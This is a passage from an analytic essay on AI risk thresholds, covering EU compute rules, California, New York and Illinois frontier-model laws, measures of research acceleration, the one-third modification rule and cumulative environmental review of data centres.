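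The code limits which models can serve as the reference. One way for a model to qualify is for its developer to complete the full assessment, find the risks acceptable and send the report to the AI Office. Model B cannot easily meet this requirement if the company used the exemption to skip part of B's assessment. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another reference or to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, so the code treats those parts as unfinished. The code does not expressly forbid chains, however, and a company could still argue that a reduced assessment counts as complete for a model entitled to the reduction.

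On this reading, a company can raise the reference only by fully assessing a newer model, so each time it must show that the total risk is acceptable. Chaining would be a loophole if the AI Office accepted reduced assessments as complete.

The other route covers models that were on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. They can serve as references without a full assessment under the code, provided the developer knows enough about them and has no reason to think their risks are unacceptable. This rule is generous for old models but does little for record-breaking ones. GPT-5 was released a month later, and a new model that beats every earlier score on the index is unlikely to stay level with a model from before July 2025 on all the relevant benchmarks. The benchmarks themselves are the weaker point, because if both models answer 98% of the questions correctly, their scores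 will look the same even if one is much better at harder tasks.

### Retesting open models after a change

Triggers based on effective compute miss some changes that make a model more dangerous. A developer might connect a model to a web browser and laboratory software without training it further, or publish the weights of a model that it previously kept on its own servers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026 by the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, proposes "delta evaluation triggers" for such cases. Developers would retest the affected parts whenever they made a material change to any of the following:

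- the training data
- the methods used after the main training
- the model's architecture
- its ability to use tools or act as an agent
- the way they release it

These triggers depend on the kind of change, so a developer cannot avoid them by keeping computation low. However, someone still has to decide which changes are material, and the proposal has no numerical limit. Retesting only the affected parts could also miss a combined effect. For example, a developer might train a model on chemistry papers for one release and give it laboratory tools in the next, testing each change separately but not how well the model uses the knowledge and tools together.

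Partly for this reason, developers would also periodically review whether cumulative trends in capability have changed the right threshold for release. Concordia AI and Z.AI also recommend setting lower thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, and testing what a well-resourced attacker could extract by modifying the weights. These precautions have to come before publication because a later review could not undo a release.

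Z.AI, which publishes open models, released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested the model first, then the company opened access through its own servers, and it published the weights only after the safety evaluations. If the partners had found a problem, Z.AI could still have kept the weights private.

Another part of the proposal works against the cumulative review. Developers would test an open model most intensively if it exceeds the best closed models, and more lightly if it is well behind them. As the best closed models improve, an open model of a given ability would therefore receive lighter testing. A model scoring 150 on Epoch's index would have matched the record in August 2025 but would have been 17 points behind in September 2026. It would be equally useful on both dates to an attacker who cannot get past the closed models' safeguards. The cumulative review could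 correct for this if developers measured trends from a fixed date.

### Measuring the pace of progress

A developer can also look for a change in the speed of progress over a year, regardless of how many releases produced it. This helps with the worry that AI systems might do so much of the research on new AI that progress accelerates beyond anyone's ability to assess it.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a test of the pace of AI progress. A company would cross the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It would also cross it if AI progress became twice as fast as expected and twice as fast as in the fastest extended period without significant help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a large part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

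Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' progress in one year. Suppose computation and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, so that effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two years of this would give 9 × 9 = 81 times, so the rate has doubled when effective compute grows about 81 times in a single year. Growth of 18 times, twice the normal factor, would be only about 1.3 years' progress at the old rate.

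Automating research would probably speed up algorithmic progress before it sped up data centre construction. If computation still grew threefold in a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 27-fold for a combined 81-fold increase, which is three years' algorithmic progress in one. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework also used a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress, as an example of its lower threshold for automated research. Doubling researchers' productivity might not meet either company's threshold, because twice the effort does not always produce twice the progress.

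The fastest extended period must cover at least three generations of models. Otherwise, one unusually large jump could become the reference, and later progress would have to be twice as fast as that jump. Anthropic's 2025 policy instead used a fixed period, from early 2018 to early 2024. At the rate of 35 times a year, two years of progress amounted to a roughly 1,000-fold increase.

A threshold on the pace of growth does not limit total growth. If effective compute grew ninefold every year, it would grow about 59,000-fold in five years without crossing the threshold. A developer therefore also needs limits on what a model can do, such as Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

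Measurements up to September 2026 showed no sustained doubling in the pace of capability growth. Epoch put the rise in its index at about 14 points a year since September 2024. The 17-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out to about 16 points a year, slightly faster but far short of the 28 that a doubling would require. Anthropic could still announce in November that it had met its threshold, because the policy also counts a doubling that the company expects. Outsiders would find an expectation harder to check than a measured doubling.

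### When AI raises the reference rate

The result of a test like this depends on the reference period. Epoch estimates that its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. If the later rate was about 15 points a year, the earlier one was about 8. The recent pace of 16 is double the earlier rate and almost the same as the later one. AI tools in early 2024 could complete only short tasks on their own, so they probably did not cause much of the acceleration, and 15 is the better reference for a test of automation. An assessor who credited AI tools with much of the acceleration would use 8 instead and conclude that the doubling had already happened.

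This choice will matter more as AI does more of the research. Suppose progress without AI's help is 15 points a year, and AI then makes each year's progress 1.4 times as fast as the previous year's.

| Year | Points gained | Compared with the previous year | Compared with the rate without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 21 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 29 | 1.4 times | 2.0 times |
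| 4 | 41 | 1.4 times | 2.7 times |

An assessor who always uses the previous year as the reference never finds a doubling, even though progress is soon several times as fast as at the start. This is risk creep in the speed of progress. Anthropic's wording avoids it by excluding periods with significant AI contributions, but someone has to decide when the contributions became significant. If the assessor mistakenly treats year 2 as free of significant AI contributions, the reference becomes 21 and the threshold 42. Progress in year 4 then falls just below the threshold, although it is 2.7 times the true rate without AI.

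Once all of a company's researchers use AI, the company can no longer observe how fast it would progress without AI. It can estimate that rate from older data, but the comparison becomes more hypothetical as computation, staff numbers and research methods change. Comparisons with the chatbots of 2023 have the same problem.

In July 2026 Anthropic decided that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI. Suppose human researchers' contribution falls from 15 points a year to 5 because the easier ideas have run out, while AI adds 10. Total progress is still 15 points a year, but it would be 5 without AI. Anthropic reasons that the slowdown elsewhere may continue to offset the help from AI, so there is a strong argument that the current trend will continue rather than accelerate. It says it wants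 the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic self-improvement by AI, and admits that this has been difficult to define.

The decision makes sense for detecting an acceleration, but the pace in this example does not show that two-thirds of the progress already comes from AI. If the human contribution stopped shrinking while AI's kept growing, the overall pace would begin to rise quickly when people were already doing little of the work. Anthropic covers part of this risk with a separate threshold for AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could sabotage its research. That threshold can apply even if progress is not accelerating.

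## Training-compute thresholds and what they count

Anthropic's old fourfold rule measured how much effective compute a model had gained since the last full assessment. Legislators have instead set a threshold on a cruder quantity, the raw training compute of a single model. The developer adds up the operations that went into the model, and if the total exceeds the threshold, certain legal duties begin. Nobody has to estimate how much the model adds to the risk or choose a baseline for comparison.

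Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. A developer uses 9 × 10^24 on the main training run, 6 × 10^23 on generating training data and 5 × 10^23 on fine-tuning. An assessor who looked only at the fine-tuning would see an addition of about 5% and might well ignore it. But it raises the total from 9.6 × 10^24 to 1.01 × 10^25, so the duties attached to the threshold apply. Splitting the fine-tuning into ten parts would not keep the developer below the threshold, because all ten count towards the same total. However, each model has its own total, so a developer who trains another from scratch starts again at zero.

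### The European line at 10^25

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission enforces this part of the Act, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the rule. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines and has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

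A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity well before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute in advance. Above the threshold, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

One way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The Commission uses a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second and a utilisation of 50% for Nvidia's H100 chip. At those figures, 10,000 H100s perform 10^25 operations in about 23 days. The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, the error is no more than 30% of the reported figure, so a company that reports 8 × 10^24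 operations in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25.

A developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission expects that level to change over time, so the EU combines a fixed compute threshold with a capability baseline that moves. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations that was among the best in 2024 could hardly have avoided the rules, but an equally capable model released in 2028 might, because it would be far behind the most advanced models by then. A developer cannot argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, since the Commission treats safeguards as part of managing the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

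Generally, developers must count all the computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training samples with an AI model and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. If it merges the weights of several models, or starts training from existing weights, it must include the computation that produced them. The Commission also treats everything the original developer does to a model after the main training run starts, including training after release, as part of the same model's life, so an updated version does not start a new count.

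Developers may leave out the computation spent on generating publicly available data, on testing, and on experiments that only inform their staff. They may also leave out the computation used to train a "parent" model for distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a larger one. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^25 operations to train a large model, 5 × 10^23 to generate private examples with it and 10^24 to train a small model on them. Only the last two count towards the small model's total, which is 1.5 × 10^24, less than a sixth of the threshold, although the small model may have acquired much of the large model's ability.

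The Commission's broad concept of a model might close this gap when one company trains both models, because the small model could then count as a later stage of the large one. The guidelines do not settle this. Their passage on a model's lifecycle only lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

### The American line at 10^26

Three US states have set their threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's and the same as in President Biden's 2023 executive order. California was first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025 after vetoing a stricter bill the year before. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

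Under California's SB 53, anyone who trains a model above the threshold must publish a short report when releasing it and must tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts toward the threshold the compute used for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other ..." that the developer applies to an earlier model.

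SB 53 also contains a marginal test. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that the public can already get in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore argue that the information is already in a textbook, but not that a rival's chatbot already provides it. This avoids the baseline that worries Alaga and Chen, in which each company can justify its model by pointing to another company's.

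The version of the RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in December 2025 covered models above 10^26 operations. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), it also covered models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. New York amended the law in March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version adopts California's definition of covered models, which has no distillation clause. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a revenue test also replaced the compute test for deciding which developers count as large. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

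Illinois's Senate Bill 315 takes effect on the same day, although Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of its duties begin only in 2028. The bill's definition of a frontier model, in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315 Enrolled*, follows California's almost word for word. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the thresholds in the three states as materially identical.

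| Computation | EU guidelines | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Counts | Counts |
| Developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts, unless the data is public | Not mentioned |
| Producing existing weights that the developer builds on | Counts | Counts if the developer modifies an earlier model; merging not mentioned |
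| Training the parent of a distilled model | Does not count | Not mentioned |

A developer in California has to decide for itself whether "computing power used to train" includes the compute used to generate millions of practice problems with another model. The answer matters only for models near the threshold, where it could determine whether they cross it.

### The one-third rule

Many companies build on models that they did not train. The AI Act puts its duties on a model's "provider", but does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result. The Commission treats the company as the provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is whether the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute.

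A company that doesn't know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not, because the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose from 10^23. The Commission chose a share over a fixed amount because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more computation. Under a fixed amount, the same modification would make a company the provider of a large model but not of a small one.

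A new provider has to document only its own modification of the model. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and manage that risk. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not have foreseen the effect of such a large change.

Suppose a model took 10^25 FLOP to train, and five companies modify it one after another, each using 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 30% of the original compute. Together the modifications add 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 150%, bringing the final model's total to 2.5 × 10^25. The Commission's guidelines compare "the training compute used for the modification" with that of the original model and give no instruction for summing a series of modifications. Because each modification is below one third, none of the five companies becomes a provider on the one-third indicator.

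If one company makes all five modifications, the Commission could reasonably add up their compute, because it already counts the original developer's later training as part of the same model. But the Commission also notes that "different considerations apply" when someone else modifies the model, so the company could argue that each modification should be counted separately.

If each company adds the same amount of computation and measures it against all the computation already in the model it received, the five shares fall from 30% to 23%, 19%, 16% and 14%. If each company instead adds 30% of the computation it inherited, the five steps would multiply the total by 1.3^5, or 3.7, and no company would have crossed the one-third threshold.

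The Commission could prevent this by always comparing with the last model for which someone took on a provider's duties. The second modification would then bring the total to 60%, and the company making it would become a provider. Anthropic's old rule of counting from the last full assessment followed the same principle. The principle would be harder to apply across companies, since the second company would acquire duties partly because of the first company's modification and might not know how much compute that modification used. Even without this change, the Commission could find that a smaller modification had changed a model significantly, because the one-third figure is only an indicator.

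The rules also leave a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose the original model was trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The modified model's total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the addition is only 31% of the original compute, so under the one-third indicator the second company is not a provider. The first company's count is still 8 × 10^24. A model above the threshold could then reach the market without anyone having to notify the Commission.

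California's SB 53 adds up the compute from a single developer's successive modifications, because its definition includes "any subsequent" fine-tuning. It probably does not cover the five companies either, because it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold. That seems to exclude a company that contributes only the last few percent.

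For now, few modifications use close to a third of the original model's training compute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimate that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the compute of the main training run, and that the largest share they knew of for a general-purpose model was about 14%. At 1% each, it would take 34 modifications to exceed a third. But they also report that improvements after the main run can raise a model's capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A company could therefore use 1% of the original compute to achieve what would otherwise have taken several times the original amount. It could also remove a model's safeguards with far less compute. Adding up the compute of successive modifications would correct how the one-third rule counts them, but the rule would still miss both of these cases.

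The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it describes as primarily forward-looking. More modifications will meet it if companies start to use much more computation for them, and fewer will if companies find ways to make the same changes with less.

### What a count per model leaves out

A developer that trains one model with 1.1 × 10^25 operations has to meet the EU's duties for systemic risk, but a developer that trains eleven models with 9 × 10^24 operations each does not, although it uses nine times as much computation. This can be sensible, because several weaker models cannot necessarily do what one stronger model can. But small independent risks from separate models add up, and only a limit on total computation would account for this.

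The laws also ignore the computation spent when people use a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) lists several ways of getting more from a finished model, such as letting it reason at length, giving it documents to consult, or asking it for many answers and keeping the best. It notes that current thresholds capture none of them. Suppose a model writes a working program in 5% of attempts and the user can test each one automatically. With fifty independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%, with no additional training compute.

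A developer may be able to reach a given level of performance with a smaller training run by using more computation per answer. Well-funded attackers benefit most from this extra computation, because they have to pay for it. Two models with the same training compute may therefore pose quite different risks depending on who uses them.

Better algorithms also weaken a fixed compute threshold. Anthropic estimated that they multiplied the capability gained from each operation by 2.8 a year from 2018 to 2024. At that rate, a model that would have needed 10^25 FLOP at the start needs 3.6 × 10^24 after one year, 1.3 × 10^24 after two and 4.6 × 10^23 after three. A developer could then match the original model with less than a twentieth of the computation and stay far below the threshold. Measured in effective compute, a fixed FLOP threshold would therefore rise 2.8-fold a year at this rate.

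At the same time, the threshold covers more and more models because developers are using more compute. Heim and Koessler put growth in training compute at about fourfold a year since 2010, close to Anthropic's estimate of 4.2. At fourfold growth, the largest training run is 16 times as large after two years and 256 times after four. A law with a fixed threshold therefore applies to more developers each year, but not to newer models that are as capable as the ones it originally covered.

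Legislators cannot solve both problems by moving the threshold. Lowering it keeps up with better algorithms but covers more small developers. Heim and Koessler also give reasons for raising it, for instance if experience shows that models just above it are harmless. Society may also adapt to a level of capability that was once alarming.

### An absolute line or a relative one

In 2025, Kumar and Manning extrapolated current trends to forecast how many models would exceed fixed compute thresholds by the end of 2028. Their median forecast was 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 FLOP (45 to 148). They expected a relative threshold, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, to catch a roughly stable number of models each year, with a median forecast of 14 to 16 and a range of 6 to 35.

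The first set of figures counts all models trained by the end of 2028, while the second counts new models each year. From 2025 through 2028, the relative threshold would cover about 60 models, or a little over a third of the 165. Kumar and Manning warn that their database is not a representative sample of models, which could distort the forecasts.

A regulator with a few dozen technical staff might well prefer 15 new models a year to an ever-growing list, but the relative line rises with the largest training run. For example, if the largest run so far used 10^27 operations, the line is at 10^26 and covers a model trained with 2 × 10^26. If the largest run then grows fourfold in a year, the line moves to 4 × 10^26, and the following year's model with 2 × 10^26 is exempt, even though better algorithms probably make it more capable than its predecessor. In effective compute, the relative line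 rises about twelvefold a year, compared with 2.8-fold for the fixed line.

If one company made a training run ten times as large as any before, every other developer might also fall below the threshold at once, even though their models had not become safer. The Frontier Model Forum admitted the same weakness in comparisons with what is already available.

An absolute threshold suits a danger that depends on a level of ability, such as guiding a beginner through the production of a virus. Twenty companies whose models have that ability are a bigger problem than one, so a rule that exempts older models when a stronger one appears reduces oversight as the danger grows. A relative threshold suits dangers that nobody has encountered yet, which are most likely to appear first in the largest models. A legislature worried about both kinds could cover any model that crosses either threshold, but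 would then have to supervise the longer of the two lists of models.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, proposes another moving threshold, set each year at a percentile of the models released. It would use an index of several measures rather than training compute alone. Such a threshold also depends on how many small models people publish. If a law covers the top 5% and developers release 200 models in a year, it covers 10. If hobbyists add 800 small models, it covers 50, although nothing has changed among the leading developers.

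### A cheap first filter

Heim and Koessler defend training-compute thresholds as a way to identify models that deserve a closer look. They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and do not want regulators to use it to decide which safeguards a model needs. They argue that a measure used as an initial filter must be available early and cost little, and that training compute meets both requirements. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without learning the company's secrets. A compute threshold also spares small companies, because large runs are expensive. Tests of capability track risk better, but nobody can run them until the model exists.

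Over the past two years, training compute has proved easier to measure than the danger a model poses. A developer can estimate compute to within 30% from its own records, whereas Hong and colleagues ran their trial for eight weeks with 153 people and still could not be sure that AI helped beginners in the laboratory. However, compute is only loosely related to danger, and the trial measured something much closer to it. It therefore makes sense to measure compute first and run trials afterwards. The EU and the states have largely followed this order. Crossing the threshold obliges a developer to assess or report on a model but does not by itself forbid its release.

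Hooker objects that the relationship between compute and risk is so uncertain, and changes so quickly, that a fixed threshold is likely to fail even as a filter. The essay cites small models that beat much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights), easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Llama 3 with 8 billion and Command R with 35 billion both outperform Falcon, which has 180 billion. Command R comes from Cohere, the company whose research lab Hooker led.

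These comparisons show that size is a poor guide across generations of models, but they are weaker evidence about training compute. For a typical language model, the Commission estimates training compute as

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. One of its sample models has 600 million parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but saw only 3.3 trillion tokens, for 7.5 × 10^22. The model with a sixth of the parameters used 1.7 times as much computation. The best small models may therefore have used more computation than their size suggests, although better data and methods also help, as Hooker argues.

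Hooker was right that the early rules were badly specified. In 2024 neither the American executive order nor the AI Act explained in detail which operations to count, and Hooker predicted that companies would exploit the gaps. A year later, the European Commission's guidelines settled much of this, including how to treat discarded samples and merged weights. The state laws still don't mention synthetic data. New York addressed distillation in a clause it later dropped, so a company can now train a small, capable model on a large model's answers with less reason to worry about the threshold.

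Heim and Koessler's recommendation that regulators count only the main training run has also become less convincing. They argued that later training took little computation and that developers repeated it too often for measurement to be practical. European and American lawmakers chose to include it anyway. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues were attributing a growing share of recent gains to techniques applied after the main run, some of which use large amounts of computation. If that continues, the broader count will matter more, though it will still miss gains from techniques that use almost no computation or that users apply themselves.

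Kumar and Manning's forecasts suggest that far more models will soon exceed the training-compute thresholds than regulators can examine closely. In 2024 Hooker pointed out that no deployed model met the 10^26 threshold and that only a handful would meet the EU's, but the concern that the thresholds would cover too few models has not held up well.

It is harder to judge how many dangerous models the threshold misses, because regulators receive notifications about models above it and no comparable information about those below it. In the findings of SB 53, California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may require further legislation.

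California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the criterion is simple and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute meets all three conditions better than any capability test does. But the department must also aim to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If it does this by raising the compute threshold as training runs grow, the threshold will become relative to the frontier instead of fixed, and the law will stop covering models as powerful as those it covers today.

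## Data centre approvals: one project or the whole build-out

Developers whose models cross the compute thresholds train and run them in data centres, and each new data centre needs its own permission to build. Planning authorities therefore face the problem of the hundred data centres in practice. Unlike AI regulators, they have about fifty years of law to guide them.

An environmental review usually has two stages. In the first, called screening, officials decide whether a project is likely to have significant effects on the environment. If they think it is, the developer must prepare a full assessment, which the authority must consider before deciding whether to approve the project. In most systems the authority can still approve a harmful project if it gives its reasons. What counts as "significant" determines whether anybody studies the effects, and later which effects the developer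 must reduce.

An assessor judges the significance of a change by estimating its size and comparing it with a reference level. They might compare noise from backup generators with the normal night-time noise at the nearest house, and nitrogen oxides with the legal limit for air in the town. Greenhouse gases have no such local reference, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. Assessors therefore often express a project's emissions as a percentage of some larger total, and the result depends heavily on which total they choose.

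### A percentage of what?

Art Data Centres has permission to build a 200 MW data centre campus outside Ennis, in the west of Ireland. If the campus ran at full power all year, it would use 1.75 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity. Ireland uses roughly 32 TWh a year. Data centres used almost a quarter of the country's electricity in 2025, up from 5% in 2015, according to The Irish Times' *Google wins planning permission for Dublin data centre extension* (2026).

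| Compared with the electricity used by | The Ennis campus equals |
|---|---|
| The whole world | 0.006% |
| All the world's data centres | 0.4% |
| Ireland | 5.5% |
| Ireland's data centres | 23% |
| 10,000 Irish homes, about as many as Ennis has | 4,200% |

Data centres run below full power. At 58% of capacity, a typical assumption, the campus would use about 1 TWh, or 3% of Ireland's electricity, but this correction matters far less than the choice of row.

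The world total is the least useful of these denominators for a planning decision, because almost any project looks negligible against it. Even Ireland's entire electricity use is only about 0.1% of the world's. The local comparison is relevant to whether the power lines can cope, but it is little help in judging the effect on the climate. The national total has the advantage that a government has set targets for it and can act on it, but a project's share of electricity use can differ from its share of emissions. Irish power stations emitted less carbon dioxide in 2025 than in 2015, although data centres were using much more of their output, because wind had replaced much of the coal and peat.

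A small percentage of national emissions can also represent a whole industry. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) examined 403 of the largest American data centres between May 2024 and April 2025. Its central estimate is that they used 82 TWh of electricity, or 1.8% of the national total, and were responsible for 45 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The 142 sites in Virginia accounted for 11.5 million tonnes, an average of about 0.08 million each. Energy use in the United States produces about 4,800 million tonnes a year, so an average Virginian site is responsible for 0.002% of the national figure, all 142 for 0.24%, and all 403 for 0.9%. Within Virginia, the 142 sites used roughly 15% of the state's electricity.

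These are average figures. Guidi and colleagues assumed that each power plant in a region supplies data centres in proportion to its annual output. This is a reasonable way to divide existing emissions among customers, but it does not measure what one more customer would add. The average Virginian site uses 0.15 TWh a year. If a coal plant emitting 1,000 grams per kilowatt-hour ran longer to supply it, that would add 0.15 million tonnes, almost twice the average figure. A gas plant emitting 400 grams would add 0.06 million. Wind power that would otherwise have gone to waste would add almost nothing.

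### Federal rules in the United States

The Council on Environmental Quality issued rules on cumulative effects in 1978, which took effect in 1979. Their definition of a cumulative impact covered past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever carried them out, including "individually minor but collectively significant actions" taken over time. Agencies also could not avoid a finding of significance by dividing a project into small parts.

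The first Trump administration deleted this definition in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In February 2025 the Council withdrew its regulations altogether, and it confirmed the withdrawal in January 2026. The National Environmental Policy Act remains in force. Since 2023 it has expressly required agencies to study "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but it does not mention cumulative ones. The Council advises agencies to study an effect if it is reasonably foreseeable, whether or not it is called cumulative. Each agency now follows its own procedures, so two agencies could treat the same group of data centres differently.

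The Supreme Court narrowed the reviews further in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The federal Surface Transportation Board had written an environmental statement of more than 3,600 pages on an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. An appeals court rejected the statement because the Board had not sufficiently studied the extra oil drilling near the line and the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. All eight justices who took part disagreed with the appeals court. The majority held that the Board did not have to study the effects of other projects that were separate in time or place, even if it could foresee them, and that judges should generally accept an agency's decision about how far to look. The other three justices reasoned more narrowly that the Board had no power to reject the railway over how people would use the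 oil.

Under this ruling, an agency reviewing a gas pipeline to a data centre's power plant could probably ignore the gas wells, and perhaps the data centre too. But the Court accepted that some projects are so closely connected that an agency may have to consider them together. It also left standing *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), where it said that an agency with several related proposals pending for one region must study their combined effects. If three companies asked the same agency for neighbouring plots of federal land for data centres, opponents could still rely on *Kleppe*.

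The majority's reasoning resembles the best argument for marginal assessment. The Board could approve or refuse the railway but did not control drilling or refining, so studying them in detail would have delayed its decision without adding much to what it could decide. The weakness is that the agencies responsible for the wells and refineries could make the same argument about the railway. Law firms expect the ruling to speed up reviews, and Beveridge & Diamond's *Shifts in NEPA Affecting Data Center Development* (2025) names data centre developers among the likely beneficiaries.

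Federal review also requires a federal decision, such as a permit, a grant or approval to use federal land. A data centre on private land may need only state and local approval, in which case neither the old definition nor the Supreme Court's ruling applies.

### California's objection to the small share

California has its own environmental review law, and long before the AI boom its courts considered whether a project's effect can be judged by its share of a larger total. In *Kings County Farm Bureau v. City of Hanford* (1990), a company wanted to build a coal-fired power plant in the San Joaquin Valley, which already had severe ozone pollution. The city's assessors compared the plant's emissions with the area's total, found that the plant's share was very small and concluded that its effect was insignificant.

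The Court of Appeal rejected this method because it makes a project look better as the surrounding problem gets worse. A plant that emits one tonne a day has a 1% share where others emit 100 tonnes, but only a 0.1% share where they emit 1,000, so permission would be easiest to get in the most polluted places. The court held that the city should have asked whether any additional amount was significant, given how serious the ozone problem already was.

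Taken literally, that question could make every project significant. In *Communities for a Better Environment v. California Resources Agency* (2002), California's Court of Appeal said the law does not treat every additional molecule of pollution as significant. It preferred a sliding scale, on which the worse the existing problem is, the smaller the contribution that counts as significant. But it also struck down a state guideline that applied an almost pure marginal test, letting officials ignore a contribution if conditions would be essentially the same with or without the project.

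The sliding scale makes most sense for harms that grow faster as the total rises. It suits carbon dioxide less well, because each tonne causes roughly the same warming. A stricter standard for carbon dioxide has to be justified on the grounds that governments have agreed on a limit and little room remains under it.

A 2015 California Supreme Court ruling shows how hard it is to apply such a limit to a single project. The developers of Newhall Ranch, a new town for about 58,000 people, predicted emissions 31% below business as usual. The state needed a 29% cut overall, so the assessors found no significant effect. The court accepted the state's target as a standard, but found no evidence that the state's average percentage cut was enough for a new town. New buildings are easier to make efficient than old ones, so they might have to do better than average for the state to reach its target.

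### The duty to consider other projects in Europe

In the European Union, the Environmental Impact Assessment Directive requires officials to consider "cumulation with other existing and/or approved projects" when they screen a proposal. A full assessment, if one is required, must also cover this cumulation and take account of existing problems in sensitive areas. The rule is narrower than the American definition of 1978 because it leaves out projects that are foreseeable but not yet approved. If ten data centres apply in the same month, each developer can argue that the other nine should be left out.

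Ireland once exempted some kinds of project, such as peat extraction and forestry planting, from environmental assessment if they were below a certain size. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country could not exempt projects by size alone when many small ones might together have significant effects. Otherwise, a developer could avoid assessment by splitting one scheme into several.

Large companies build data centres in phases, which raises the same issue within one site. In 2016 Apple received permission for the first of eight data halls in its masterplan for Athenry, County Galway. Opponents argued that the planning board had to assess the electricity demand of the entire masterplan (The Irish Times, *Apple data centre approval ‘ignored climate change obligations’*). Apple abandoned the project, but the Supreme Court still decided the appeal because it would affect other data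 centres, and dismissed it (Irish Examiner, *Supreme Court rejects Galway residents' appeal over Apple data centre first stage*). The board had to take account of the later phases as far as practicable, but did not have to fully assess buildings for which Apple had not applied.

A sensible reason to assess the first hall alone is that Apple might never have built the other seven, or might have built them ten years later with different equipment. But once a company has built the first hall, the site has a grid connection, roads and staff, and the next hall becomes a smaller addition to an existing campus.

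An Irish judge has also accepted that the carbon dioxide from generating a data centre's electricity is an indirect effect that the developer must assess, but this did not settle what those emissions should be compared with.

### Ennis and the ceiling for the electricity sector

Ireland has national carbon budgets and, within them, a ceiling for each sector of the economy. The ceiling for electricity is 20 million tonnes for 2026 to 2030. Section 15 of the Climate Action and Low Carbon Development Act requires public bodies to act consistently with the government's climate plans and objectives "as far as practicable".

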